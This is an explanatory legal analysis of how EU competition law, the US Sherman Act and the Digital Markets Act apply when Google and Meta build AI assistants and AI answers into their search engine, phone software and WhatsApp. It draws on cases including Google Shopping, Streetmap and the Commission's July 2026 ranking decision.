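# Self-preferencing, tying and quality degradation: how antitrust law applies to AI assistants built into dominant platforms

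## AI assistants inside search engines, phones and messaging apps, and the law they meet

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, limits what a firm with great market power may do to its rivals and customers. Courts developed most of its concepts in cases about older products, including car tyres, nail guns and the Windows operating system. Since 2023 the companies that run the largest search engines, phone operating systems and messaging apps have been adding their own generative AI to those products, and regulators have begun to ask whether some of this breaks the law. It is not yet clear whether the older concepts fit the new conduct.

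Here, an *AI answer* is text that a language model writes and a search engine shows on its results page in response to a query. A *built-in assistant* is a general-purpose AI assistant that a platform owner places inside its own search engine, operating system or app. It can chat, draft, plan and look things up.

### Three products

Google Search shows two kinds of AI answer. AI Overviews, which Google launched in the United States in May 2024, are summaries that appear on an ordinary results page without the user asking for them. AI Mode is a chat-style version of Search that the user opens to ask longer questions and follow-ups. It is not the default, but a follow-up question to an AI Overview takes the user straight there, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported after Google's developer conference in May.

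Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in July that the company had since joined the two in one search experience (*Q2 2026 earnings call*). By November, the search consultant Haynes (2026) was describing AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming a single product (*Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*). Google had already called AI "built into Search and integral to how Search functions" in its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*. This integration matters legally because several antitrust theories require two separate products.

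Meta AI reached European users of WhatsApp in March 2025, according to *Innovation or Infringement?* (Davies, 2025), an analysis of AI integration under EU law by a competition-law researcher who once worked at Google. A blue circle in the app opens the assistant, which Meta also built into the app's search function. Meta suggests using it to plan a group trip or settle a debate. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could also message rival assistants. The EU's competition commissioner named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among them in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Meta then blocked them, and in June 2026 the European Commission ordered it to restore their free access while an investigation continues.

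The third example is Gemini on Android, the phone operating system that Google makes and that Samsung and many others install. Gemini is taking over there from the older Google Assistant. A user calls it up by holding a button or speaking a phrase, on top of whatever app is open. Gemini also exists as a separate app and a website, and iPhone owners can install it too. The tie to the operating system is growing: Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, announced a new area of the Android screen, called Android Halo, to display the progress of agents such as Google's Gemini Spark. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps.)

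Microsoft has also built its Copilot assistant into Windows and its Office programs, and Apple has shipped Siri with the iPhone since 2011.

### How Google produces an AI answer

Google often shows no AI summary, because its systems first estimate whether one would add anything to the ordinary results. Google does not publish the criteria, so outsiders have to infer them by sending queries and counting how often a summary appears. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries in the form of a question and 84.3% for those beginning with "how". It also varied by topic, from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure to 3.5% for beauty and fashion, with politics at 7.5%. The overall rate is a poor guide to what ordinary users see, since half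 the queries concerned sport and all of them came from lists of what was trending that day, but the gap between questions and other queries is too large for this sampling to explain.

If the system is going to answer, a model next writes several related queries, a step that Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for all these queries from the Search index, the stored copy of the web that Google built for its search engine. The model then composes a summary from passages in those pages, with links to pages that support it. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight links.

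Google places the AI Overview above every other unpaid result, so users have to scroll past it to reach the familiar list. Advertisements are placed separately. The study by Xu and colleagues found 7,583 pages with an AI Overview, of which 164 also carried a search advertisement. An advertisement appeared above the AI Overview on 39 of those 164 pages, and none appeared inside it. Shopping queries, where Google sells most of its advertising, were rare in the sample, so these counts probably understate how often advertisements and AI Overviews appear together.

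Meta AI and Gemini answer within a conversation, with no list of results underneath for the answer to push down. Other makers of assistants therefore have the most to lose from a built-in assistant, whereas an AI answer in Search also affects the websites that supplied its material.

### Reach and market share

Pichai said in May 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. The Gemini app passed 1 billion in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). WhatsApp has more than 2 billion users (PPC Land, 2026), and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across all of Meta's apps. These are mostly the owners' own counts, and they measure different things. A person becomes a user of AI Overviews by typing a question into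 Google, without choosing to use it. The Gemini figure covers the app on every device, so it does not show how many people came to it through Android.

The most careful market-share figures for the platforms that host these assistants come from antitrust cases and are some years old. In 2024 a US federal court put Google's share of general search queries in the United States at 89% for 2020, and at nearly 95% on mobile devices. The European Commission found in 2018 that Google had more than 90% of general search in most countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In the same decision, it found that Android had over 95% of the worldwide market, excluding China, for smartphone operating systems that phone makers can license. That figure excludes iPhones because Apple does not license its system. The search figures also exclude chatbots. If people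 now ask ChatGPT much of what they used to ask Google, Google would have a smaller share of a market that included chatbots.

In its press release *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission concludes that Meta has "at first sight" been dominant in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It has not published a market share figure for WhatsApp. The law firm Steptoe explains that the conclusion rests on WhatsApp's very large European user base and strong network effects. The app becomes more useful to each person as more of their contacts use it, which makes it hard to leave.

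The market for assistants themselves is much less settled. Rijo reports figures from the measurement firm Comscore, which tracked the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in 2026. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose panel sizes or margins of error for these figures.

### What an owner gains by building AI in

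The obvious gain for a platform owner that builds in an assistant is distribution. The maker of a new assistant normally has to persuade people to try it, but a platform owner can skip that step by putting its assistant in products people already use. Fortune (2026) drew this lesson from Google's figures, noting that the company uses its existing products to spread new AI features worldwide. Defaults then help keep these users, because many people stay with whichever assistant opens first, even though a rival app may be free and take only a minute to install.

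It is harder to say how much distribution helps an assistant. ChatGPT became the leading assistant although OpenAI owned no dominant search engine or phone system. Google's distribution could explain ChatGPT's fall in Comscore's data, but Gemini having become a better product could explain it equally well. Fortune attributes Google's recovery from a slow start to the better product.

Data is a less visible gain. An advisory group of EU regulators, whose paper PPC Land summarised in December 2025, singled out user interaction data, the record of what people ask and what they do with the reply. Large platforms collect a lot of this data and do not share it. More users produce more data, which helps to improve the assistant and attract more users. The regulators expected this loop to widen the platforms' existing lead, but they raised this as a concern and did not measure the effect.

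Google also has advertising revenue to protect. Google Search and related services earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). When a user takes a question to another company's assistant, Google loses the chance to sell ads on a results page. An AI answer inside Search keeps the user on the page. Pichai credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years, and said Google's approach to AI in Search was to build the experience first, "followed by monetization". Most of the advertising gain from the Gemini app is still to come, and Alphabet's results for the quarter did not mention advertising in the app.

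None of these motives is improper in itself. A small company would also want wide distribution and a steady supply of data.

### Dominance, leveraging and foreclosure

*Dominance* is market power great enough that a firm can act largely without regard to its rivals and customers. The nearest American term is monopoly power. EU courts presume dominance from a lasting market share of 50% or more unless the circumstances are exceptional, while American courts usually look for a higher share, often two-thirds or above. Dominance is legal in both systems, but in the EU it brings what the Court of Justice calls a special responsibility not to impair competition, so a dominant firm may have to avoid practices that its smaller rivals are free to use.

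*Leveraging* means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. Google would be leveraging if it used its power in search to win users for an assistant, and so would Meta if it used WhatsApp in the same way. As Davies notes, EU law can apply to an abuse that affects a market other than the one the firm dominates, but the enforcer must define both markets and show that the AI feature belongs in the affected market.

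American law makes leveraging claims harder to prove. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court required a "dangerous probability" that the firm will monopolise the second market too. That would be difficult to show today, with Gemini at 30% of US prompts and ChatGPT at 50%. A US plaintiff might do better to argue instead that assistants threaten Google's existing monopoly in search, and that Google builds in its own assistant to protect that monopoly.

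*Foreclosure* means making it harder or impossible for rivals to reach customers or inputs. A ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp cuts off a route to customers. YouTube's rules restrict access to an input by barring other AI developers from training models on its videos, while requiring creators who upload there to let Google use them.

### Three legal routes

An enforcer who objects to a built-in assistant can use three main bodies of law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. The US Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements in section 1 and monopolisation in section 2. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation, imposes fixed duties on very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers".

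| Route | What the enforcer must prove |
|---|---|
| Article 102 | Dominance in a defined market; conduct that departs from "competition on the merits" and is capable of excluding rivals, or unfair terms that exploit customers; a possible effect on trade between EU countries |
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement between separate parties; an unreasonable restraint of trade, which in most cases means showing harm to competition and answering the firm's justifications |
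| Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopoly power in a defined market; exclusionary conduct that gained or preserved it. For an attempt: exclusionary conduct, intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success |
| DMA | Designation of the firm and the service; breach of a listed duty. No proof of dominance or of harmful effects |

The case changes a good deal depending on which law the enforcer uses. Section 1 suits the contracts by which Google gets its services onto other companies' phones, but fits less easily where Google redesigns its own results page, since it needs no one's agreement to do that. Under Article 102, the enforcer need only show that conduct is capable of excluding rivals, not that they have already gone, and the firm may reply with an objective justification. The DMA makes most of this argument unnecessary. The Commission designated Google Search, Android and WhatsApp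 in 2023, so the regulation covers the platform in each of the three examples. A gatekeeper has no general defence that its conduct benefits users. But the DMA covers only the practices on its list, which the EU's legislators settled in 2022, before ChatGPT was on the market.

Article 102 and section 2 both leave a firm free to win by offering something better, but with built-in AI the same change can improve the product and exclude rivals. Davies gives an example from Google's own launch material, in which a user asks for a three-day meal plan and gets one with a link to a recipe site for each meal. The user still has to click through to cook anything, so Davies sees little reason to worry about competition there. If the AI answer includes enough of what the user wanted, as publishers complain it does with news, the user no longer needs to click, and the website that supplied the material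 loses a visit it needed. Likewise, an assistant one tap away inside WhatsApp is convenient because people don't have to look for another, but makers of rival assistants need people to look.

In an earlier case about its shopping-comparison service, Google argued that improving a product is competition on the merits and so can never be an abuse. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2024, holding that a change that improves a service can still be unlawful if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. An enforcer can therefore accept that an AI Overview is useful, but must identify what Google did beyond making Search better.

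## Self-preferencing under general competition law: the Google Shopping test

*Self-preferencing* means a platform treats its own service better than rival services that depend on the platform. In *Google Shopping*, the EU courts worked out when this breaches Article 102. Google argued in that case that improving a product can never be an abuse. The European Commission opened proceedings in 2010, and the final judgment came in 2024.

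### What Google did with its shopping results

A comparison-shopping service collects offers from online shops so that people can compare them, but sells nothing itself. Google launched one, called Froogle, in the United States in 2002 and in parts of Europe about two years later, at first on its own page. According to the final judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc. v European Commission* (2024), Google then began to group product results in a box above the general results on its ordinary results page, and added pictures from 2007. By 2013 the European boxes held only advertisements, with images and prices, and Google called them Shopping Units.

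Rival comparison services could appear on the same page only as plain blue links. Google also used adjustment algorithms, including Panda, that tended to push these services down the ranking, and it did not apply them to its own boxes. The Commission objected to the combination of these practices because Google did not apply the same relevance criteria to itself as to its rivals. It did not object to the criteria themselves, or to Google promoting shopping results that it thought relevant.

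In June 2017 the Commission found that Google had abused its dominant position in 13 countries, fined it €2.42 billion and ordered it to position and display rival services by the same methods as its own. Much of the evidence concerned traffic. Visits from Google to almost all the rival services had fallen over a long period in each country, while visits to Google's own service had risen. The Commission inferred that rivals might close, innovation might suffer and consumers might no longer find the most relevant services.

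The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld most of the Commission's decision in 2021. It annulled the finding that the conduct could also harm competition in general search, so an enforcer who thinks AI Overviews strengthen Google's position in general search would have to prove that separately.

Google appealed again and lost. It had argued that the case was about a refusal to share its boxes, and that a dominant firm must share only what rivals cannot do without. The Court of Justice answered that Google had already let rivals onto its results page and the dispute was about the terms on which they appeared. Google also argued that the importance of its traffic and the habits of its users were relevant only to the effects of its conduct, not to whether the conduct was improper. The Court held that they were part of the context and helped show whether Google's shopping service had succeeded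 on its merits.

Self-preferencing is abusive only if the circumstances make it so. The Court said expressly that a dominant firm does not, as a general rule, depart from competition on the merits merely by treating its own products better than those of its competitors.

### The argument in five premises

Apart from dominance, which Google did not contest, the case against it rested on these premises:

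1. Traffic from Google's results pages is important to the rival services. More visitors attract more merchants to a comparison site, which makes the site more useful, and losing visitors can start a decline.
2. Users concentrate on the first three to five results, and tend to assume that the most visible results are the most relevant.
3. The diverted visits are a large share of the rivals' traffic, and the rivals cannot effectively replace them from other sources.
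4. Google treats results differently according to whose service they come from, without a good reason.
5. In these circumstances, the conduct is capable of excluding equally efficient rivals or hindering their growth.

The Court accepted that different kinds of conduct may need different kinds of analysis, so an enforcer need not examine all of these factors in every case. In a case about a messaging app, for example, it could leave out the habits of people reading search results. But it would need to replace that factor with something else based on "specific, tangible points of analysis and evidence".

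The Commission must show that the conduct caused the actual or potential effects, but it does not always have to reconstruct what the market would have looked like without it. It can point to a change in the market that coincided with the conduct, and support the causal link with the views of customers, suppliers and other firms in the market.

### Applying the premises to AI Overviews

Google's rivals are less obvious here, but Davies proposes news publishers. He treats news as a separate market from search because independent news organisations are long established and many readers pay for them. He argues that Google enters this market when an AI Overview gives readers enough of a story that they do not click through to the article.

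Publishers need visits to sell advertising and subscriptions. Traffic matters to them in a slightly different way than it does to comparison shopping services, since a newspaper does not become more useful to each reader when more people read it. Losing visitors could still lead to further losses if a publisher cuts its newsroom in response and then has less to bring readers back.

The Commission's findings about user behaviour apply readily to the AI Overview, which has the position that users notice and trust most. It may divert more visits than a Shopping Unit did, because users still had to click to buy a product they saw in the Unit but may have no reason to click after reading a summary.

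Publishers will differ greatly in their ability to replace the lost visits. In *Google Shopping* the Commission considered alternatives including mobile apps, direct visits, social networks, text advertisements and other search engines, and found that none was an adequate replacement. A national newspaper whose subscribers open its app every morning might manage with less traffic from Google. A small site that explains how to bleed a radiator probably could not, because most of its readers discover it through Google. Davies says only that Google is "conceivably" a source of traffic that news sites could not effectively replace.

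If publishers can prove that they depend on Google, their falling traffic would be natural evidence that Google's conduct can exclude them. But the Court also relied on the finding that Google's shopping service had not succeeded on its merits. When a reader stops at an AI Overview because it has answered the question, some of the diversion is due to the quality of the answer. An enforcer would need to separate that from the effect of the Overview's position on the page. One way would be to show some users the same Overview lower down.

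That leaves unequal treatment, and it is here that Davies thinks the theory fits badly.

### Can Google favour something it does not rank?

Davies argues that self-preferencing requires the platform's service and rival services to compete with each other on the platform. In *Google Shopping*, Google's comparison service could have appeared among the ordinary results, but Google put it in a box instead. Some Google employees had worried that the service was unlikely to rank high in the ordinary results. An AI Overview, by contrast, exists only as a feature of the results page. It is not a standalone product, and Google does not rank it. Davies concludes that an enforcer might do better to allege tying, which does not require a standalone product in the ranking.

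The best reply is that Google did not rank its shopping boxes either. Exempting them from the ranking and demotion that rivals faced was part of the abuse. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that the boxes were not separate from the results page, even though they stood out on it. By 2013 a user who clicked on a product in a Shopping Unit went straight to the seller, and could compare prices and buy without opening a Google shopping site. Google argued before the General Court that showing these units did not favour any Google comparison service, and lost. If Davies's distinction were decisive, Google could have escaped liability by closing its separate shopping page and keeping the boxes.

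This reply deals with the point about ranking, but publishers still have a problem with the comparison. In *Google Shopping* the favoured service and its rivals were of the same kind, and the Court stressed that Google had sorted results by origin, not content. Google can say that it places an AI Overview at the top because it is a summary, and that it would put a news article among the links no matter who wrote it. A rival AI company could answer this more easily. Perplexity also writes summaries with links to sources, and Google would have to explain why it does not let them compete for the space at the top of its page.

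Davies suggests that Google might achieve equal treatment by publishing Gemini's news summaries as pages and ranking them by the same rules as publishers' articles and other providers' AI summaries. He offers this as a way for Google to comply with the law, but it could also serve as a standard for judging the present design.

The abuse in *Google Shopping* also combined two practices: Google displayed its own results prominently and used algorithms to demote its rivals. An AI Overview pushes the links below it further down the screen, but that alone does not change their order. The Court upheld a finding about both practices together and did not decide whether prominent display would have been enough. An AI Overview also usually links to several publishers, a benefit that Google's shopping boxes did not give rival shopping services.

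The Commission seems to have thought it had a stronger case on other grounds. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, the Commission's concern about the results page was that Google may be imposing unfair terms on publishers by using their content without paying them or letting them refuse.

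### Streetmap, and a map at the top of the page

Google won an English case whose facts are closer to those of AI Overviews. Streetmap, founded in 1997, was one of the three main online map services in Britain in June 2007, when Google began showing a clickable image from Google Maps at the top of the results page for place searches. Google did not change the ranking of the blue links to other map sites, but the image pushed them down the page. Streetmap's business went into liquidation in 2009.

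The judge in *Streetmap.EU Limited v Google Inc* (Roth, 2016) assumed that Google was dominant in search and accepted that favouring one's own product can be an abuse. He gave the example of a dominant supermarket that reserves its best shelves for its own brands of tea, sugar and biscuits, although customers can still find other brands elsewhere in the shop. This could be unlawful if shelf position really matters to sales. Streetmap lost because it could not show that the position of Google's map had mattered enough.

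Streetmap relied most on a test that Google had run on American users over four days in December 2006. Users clicked on the new box 35.6% of the time, against 32.8% for the older version, which had no image. But Google had also become better at predicting who wanted a map, so the new box appeared for only 70% as many queries. Roth calculated the clicks from 1,000 searches that would have triggered the old box. That box also listed rival maps, which had received about a tenth of its clicks, so Google Maps would get clicks from 29.5% of the searches, or 295. The new box would appear for 700 of the searches and receive 249 clicks (35.6% of 700). On these figures, the new design had not sent more people to Google Maps.

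Roth thought that some users had read what they needed from the small map without clicking through to a full-size one. The count of clicks helped Google in that case, but Roth noted that the American test did not measure how many visits other map sites had lost. AI Overviews work in much the same way, and when a user stops at the results page, the publisher loses a visit. An enforcer would have to count the visits publishers did not get as well as those Google's own services gained.

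The British data were worse for Streetmap. In January 2007 it had 3.6 million visitors but only 951,000 clicks from Google. Most of those clicks seem to have come from searches for Streetmap's name, which never brought up Google's map. Streetmap also had ordinary commercial problems. Google Maps had let users drag the map with a mouse since its launch, but Streetmap offered this only in December 2008. Google also gave businesses a free map for their websites, while Streetmap charged for one of its versions.

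Roth called effect the hardest question in the case. Because Google was not dominant in online maps, he required a likely effect that was serious or appreciable. The Court of Justice set no such threshold in *Google Shopping*, although the harm there was also in a market Google did not dominate. An EU enforcer today would therefore have an easier task than Streetmap had. Roth also held, in the alternative, that Google's design was objectively justified. Streetmap later lost an appeal (Computing, *Streetmap loses appeal over Google's promotion of Google Maps*).

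The two judgments can be reconciled on their facts, because comparison-shopping sites got a large share of their visitors from Google and Streetmap did not. A publisher complaining about AI Overviews would therefore want to know early what share of its readers come from Google searches that don't include the publisher's name.

### Meta AI and Gemini

Unequal treatment is easier to show in WhatsApp. When Davies wrote in August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT there as an experimental service that people could message like any other contact. ChatGPT had no equivalent of Meta AI's button or place in the search bar. The two assistants do the same kind of work, so ChatGPT is a like service for comparison. Under the interim measures, rivals can again compete inside the app.

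Dependence is much harder to show. Davies expects that an authority would have to prove that WhatsApp is an important channel for rival assistants and that they could not effectively replace it. He calls this "exceedingly hard" because most of them find their users elsewhere. If Meta gave Meta AI every advantage in WhatsApp, OpenAI's users would lose some convenience, but OpenAI would keep its main routes to them, its own website and app.

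A smaller company might have a better claim. Luzia, a Spanish start-up, began as a chatbot on WhatsApp, and such a firm may have few other ways to reach people who would never install a separate assistant app. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that abuse can include obstructing potential competitors before they have properly entered a market, and that access need not be indispensable when the complaint concerns unfair terms. An authority could therefore argue that WhatsApp matters to new assistants, even if it matters little to ChatGPT. The authority would need figures on how new assistants find their first users, and on how many people use the blue circle because it is already there.

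A ban on rivals prompted the Commission's WhatsApp case, and the law has separate rules for refusals of access, though Macfarlanes says the case reflects a concern about self-preferencing.

Gemini on Android raises a similar problem of dependence. Rival assistants are available as Android apps, so a self-preferencing case would concern any advantages that Google keeps for Gemini, such as a button that opens it on top of other apps. An authority would have to show that users choose an assistant because of such features, and that rivals cannot attract them in other ways.

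### Why American law has no such rule

The Sherman Act contains no general duty to treat rivals as well as oneself. The leading case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), was in effect about self-preferencing. Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and the plaintiff alleged that it filled rivals' orders for access on worse terms than its own to keep customers from leaving. Telecommunications law already required Verizon to share its network. The Supreme Court declined to add an antitrust duty because forced sharing can discourage firms from investing and would require judges to set the terms of access.

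The Court left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen. The owner of three of the town's four mountains had ended a profitable joint ski pass with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full retail price. A monopolist that gives up profits in this way, apparently to weaken a rival, may be liable.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) unanimously closed its inquiry into bias in Google's search results in January 2013 without bringing a case. It accepted that some rivals had lost traffic when Google gave more prominence to its own specialised results, but concluded that Google could plausibly justify the changes as improvements for users. Four years later, the European Commission imposed a record fine on Google for much the same conduct. The outcomes differed partly because American courts are more reluctant than EU courts to second-guess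 a product design that has a plausible benefit.

A group of US states led by Colorado later tried again, alleging that Google had designed its results page to hold back specialised search sites, such as those for travel and local businesses. In 2023 Judge Amit Mehta rejected that claim before trial for lack of evidence that the design had harmed competition in the markets at issue, but he let the claims about Google's exclusive contracts proceed. Congress has not legislated against self-preferencing. In 2022 a Senate committee approved a ban for the largest platforms, but the full Senate never voted on it.

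A plaintiff in the United States therefore has to plead something more specific than favouritism. It might allege tying, an exclusive contract, a product change whose only real function is to exclude, or the end of a profitable arrangement, as in Aspen. It must also show harm in a market that the defendant monopolises or nearly monopolises, which is difficult for publishers because they do not compete with Google in general search. A maker of AI assistants could argue that Google is protecting its search monopoly, but it would still have to explain what Google did to exclude it besides offering its own answers.

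### The search for a limiting principle

Some European scholars think that the EU has gone too far in the other direction. The debate is older than the *Google Shopping* decision. *Self-Preferencing Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Ahlborn, Leslie and O'Reilly, 2020) refers to a 2015 exchange between Bo Vesterdorf, a former president of the General Court, and the law professor Nicolas Petit. Vesterdorf thought that a dominant platform owes its rivals equal treatment only when they cannot do without it, and Petit published a reply.

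The best-known critic is Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a professor of competition law. Introducing his paper in Chillin'Competition's *NEW PAPER* (2020), he wrote that there is nothing "inherently suspicious" in a firm favouring its own affiliate. Firms often expand into neighbouring products because the products work better or cost less together. In the paper, *Self-Preferencing: Yet Another Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles*, he argues that self-preferencing is not a sound category in law or economics. The term can cover both classic tying and cases that would require an authority to redesign a product or business model. He also worries that authorities will use the label to avoid proving that rivals cannot do without the platform, a requirement that once kept many such cases out of court.

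The concern has some force with AI, because "self-preferencing" could describe an AI Overview at the top of a results page, a button in WhatsApp or Copilot inside Microsoft Word, and the remedies would be quite different. A more recent article, *Self-Preferencing: The Zelig of Competition Policy in Digital Markets*, also argues that nobody has yet clearly characterized the practice, and predicts that AI services will draw more attention to it.

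The Court of Justice has since partly answered this by holding that favouritism is unlawful only in particular circumstances. It also explained that it did not require indispensability because, when a platform has already let rivals in, an order to treat them fairly interferes less with its property and freedom of contract than an order to admit them. *Streetmap* shows, at least under English law, that a requirement to prove effects can stop a weak claim. But courts apply these limits after years of gathering evidence, so they are little help to an engineer at Meta deciding where to put a button.

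A more precise definition might help. Haupt (2026), in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, borrows one from research on algorithmic discrimination. Roughly, a platform prefers itself if it would treat the same product differently if someone else owned it. The definition accounts for legitimate reasons for a difference, such as faster delivery, and for features that are proxies for ownership. In an online shop with thousands of comparable products, a researcher could try to estimate this difference from data, though Haupt acknowledges that this is difficult. For AI Overviews there is little data to use, because the test depends on how Google would treat an identical summary by another company, and Google has never put one in that position.

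The European Commission adopted its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) in September. They include a separate framework for self-preferencing, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that exclusive dealing is presumed harmful, but for self-preferencing the Commission must still bring more detailed evidence that the conduct may harm competition. This partly answers the critics, though Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the Guidelines still leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. In the DMA, EU legislators had already banned the largest platforms outright from ranking their own products and services more favourably.

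## The Digital Markets Act's ban on favourable ranking

Under Article 6(5) of the DMA, a gatekeeper must not treat its own services and products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar ones from other companies. Crawling is how a search engine collects web pages for its index. The gatekeeper must also rank under transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. The duty has applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024, and in July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had been in breach since that day.

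Because the DMA requires no proof of dominance or harm, the Commission can enforce Article 6(5) without most of the work it had to do in *Google Shopping*. The 153-page July decision contains no analysis of effects, according to Rijo's detailed account, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026). Benefits to users are not a defence, because the DMA grants exemptions only on narrow grounds such as public health and public security. Borrowing defences from older antitrust cases is also difficult, because the General Court held in *Bytedance v Commission*, a case brought by TikTok's owner, that competition case law does not automatically apply to the DMA.

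The arguments are therefore mostly about definitions. The DMA defines ranking broadly enough to include the prominence of a result, even when a service shows only one. But the definition covers only search engines, social networks, video platforms, virtual assistants and intermediation services such as app stores. It leaves out messaging apps and operating systems, so Article 6(5) is of little use against Meta AI's blue circle in WhatsApp or the button that opens Gemini on Android, though it would apply if Google pushed Gemini up the rankings in its app store. The Commission relied on a different duty when it ordered Google in July 2026 to open Android to rival assistants.

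### The decision of July 2026

The European Commission opened its investigation in March 2024 and sent Alphabet its preliminary findings a year later. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the final decision in case DMA.100193, covers nine services. Six help people buy or find something: shopping results, flights, trains, lodging, local places and Google Maps. The other three are translation, sports information and games.

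The fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover in 2025. The DMA allows fines of up to 10%, which would have been roughly €35.6 billion. Alphabet argued that it should pay nothing because the law was so new. The Commission gave that argument some weight, but found that after repeated meetings on the subject, Alphabet "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking a clearly worded rule.

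The order to stop matters more than the fine. Alphabet had 60 days to end the breach, and the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it is late. Alphabet can comply either by giving similar third-party services the same prominence as its own or by removing that prominence from its own.

### When a box on the results page becomes a separate service

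The Commission applied a test with three conditions: Alphabet offers a service that is distinct from or additional to Google Search and appears in or alongside the search results; other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks there; and Alphabet treats its own service more favourably than theirs.

Most of the dispute was about the first part, because a search engine cannot favour a separate service if everything on the results page is part of the search service. The Commission started from EU law, which defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in which they can find information related to their query. A unit on the results page can fall outside that definition in either of two ways.

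Whether a unit counts as a distinct service depends partly on what users can do with it. Google's lodging unit listed up to four places to stay and had a calendar, a guest selector, filters and a map that users could drag. In the Commission's view, a unit that lets people filter and compare competing offers on the page, with a view to a transaction, does more than search. For queries unrelated to buying, a unit is a distinct service if it lets people do something on the page other than search the internet. Google's translation box qualifies because people use it to translate phrases.

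A unit can also qualify as a distinct service because of where its content comes from. Google fills its sports results mainly with data that it licenses from a pre-selected group of suppliers instead of drawing on the web at large. This makes the sports unit a distinct service even if the user only reads the score. The games unit, which appears for queries such as "play solitaire", qualifies in both ways because people play in the unit and Alphabet writes the games itself instead of finding them on websites.

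Alphabet objected to the whole approach. It pointed out that the DMA lets search results take any format, including direct answers, and argued that searching "in principle, all websites" is a minimum qualification for being a search engine, not a limit on what one may show. It added that crawling often misses fresh information, so search engines also use licensed data and feeds from businesses. It also argued that a service is separate only if people use it for a different purpose, which the Commission would have to establish with evidence about users. The Commission accepted the point about format but held that purpose is objective and that it could judge this from a unit's functions and the tasks it performs.

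Alphabet has some support in the DMA's preamble, which mentions groups of results that are "considered or used by certain end users" as a distinct or additional service. A court could read this as requiring at least some evidence about users. Alphabet's objection also seems stronger against the test of where content comes from than against the test of function. A calendar and a booking filter plainly change what a person can do on the page, but someone checking a football score has no reason to care whether Google licensed the score or found it on a website.

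The other two parts of the test, similarity and favourable treatment, were easier for the Commission to establish. Similarity depends on function, so the Commission did not have to show that users would switch from one service to the other, as it usually must when defining a market under Article 102. Kicker.de and lequipe.fr both report sports results, and Google ranks both as ordinary links. On favourable treatment, Google's shopping unit led to a preview page with prices, ratings and shipping costs, and Google's product results had their own tab at the top of the page, which no rival had. Google had given comparison sites an enhanced box in March 2024, but the Commission decided that this did not make up for the difference.

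### Four kinds of AI answer

The decision makes no finding on AI Overviews or AI Mode. The European Commission's press release, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), takes note of Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to both products. The Commission did not describe the proposals and said only that talks would continue. The press release also covers a separate fine over Google Play. Rijo thinks a future AI decision could borrow the ranking decision's reasoning "without inventing anything new". That is an inference, as is any application of the test to AI answers. The result seems to depend heavily on what kind of answer Google shows.

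An AI Overview that only summarises web pages is probably part of the search engine. The user can read it and follow its links but can't filter offers or carry out a task, and Google selects the pages from an index that in principle covers the whole web. If so, Article 6(5) does not restrict where Google puts the summary. In a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview, a Frankfurt court also took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product under Article 6(5), though according to Rijo it acknowledged that the status of such summaries is unresolved. The opposing argument is that Google's model writes a new text that exists on no website, much as Google writes its own solitaire game. This comparison is weak as long as the text follows the pages it links to, and would be stronger if the model answered from its training without retrieving anything.

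Publishers can rely on Article 6(5) only if the summary is a separate service from search, which is the first part of the test. If it is, they don't have to prove that they lost visits. Otherwise they would need Article 102, however strong their evidence of lost visits.

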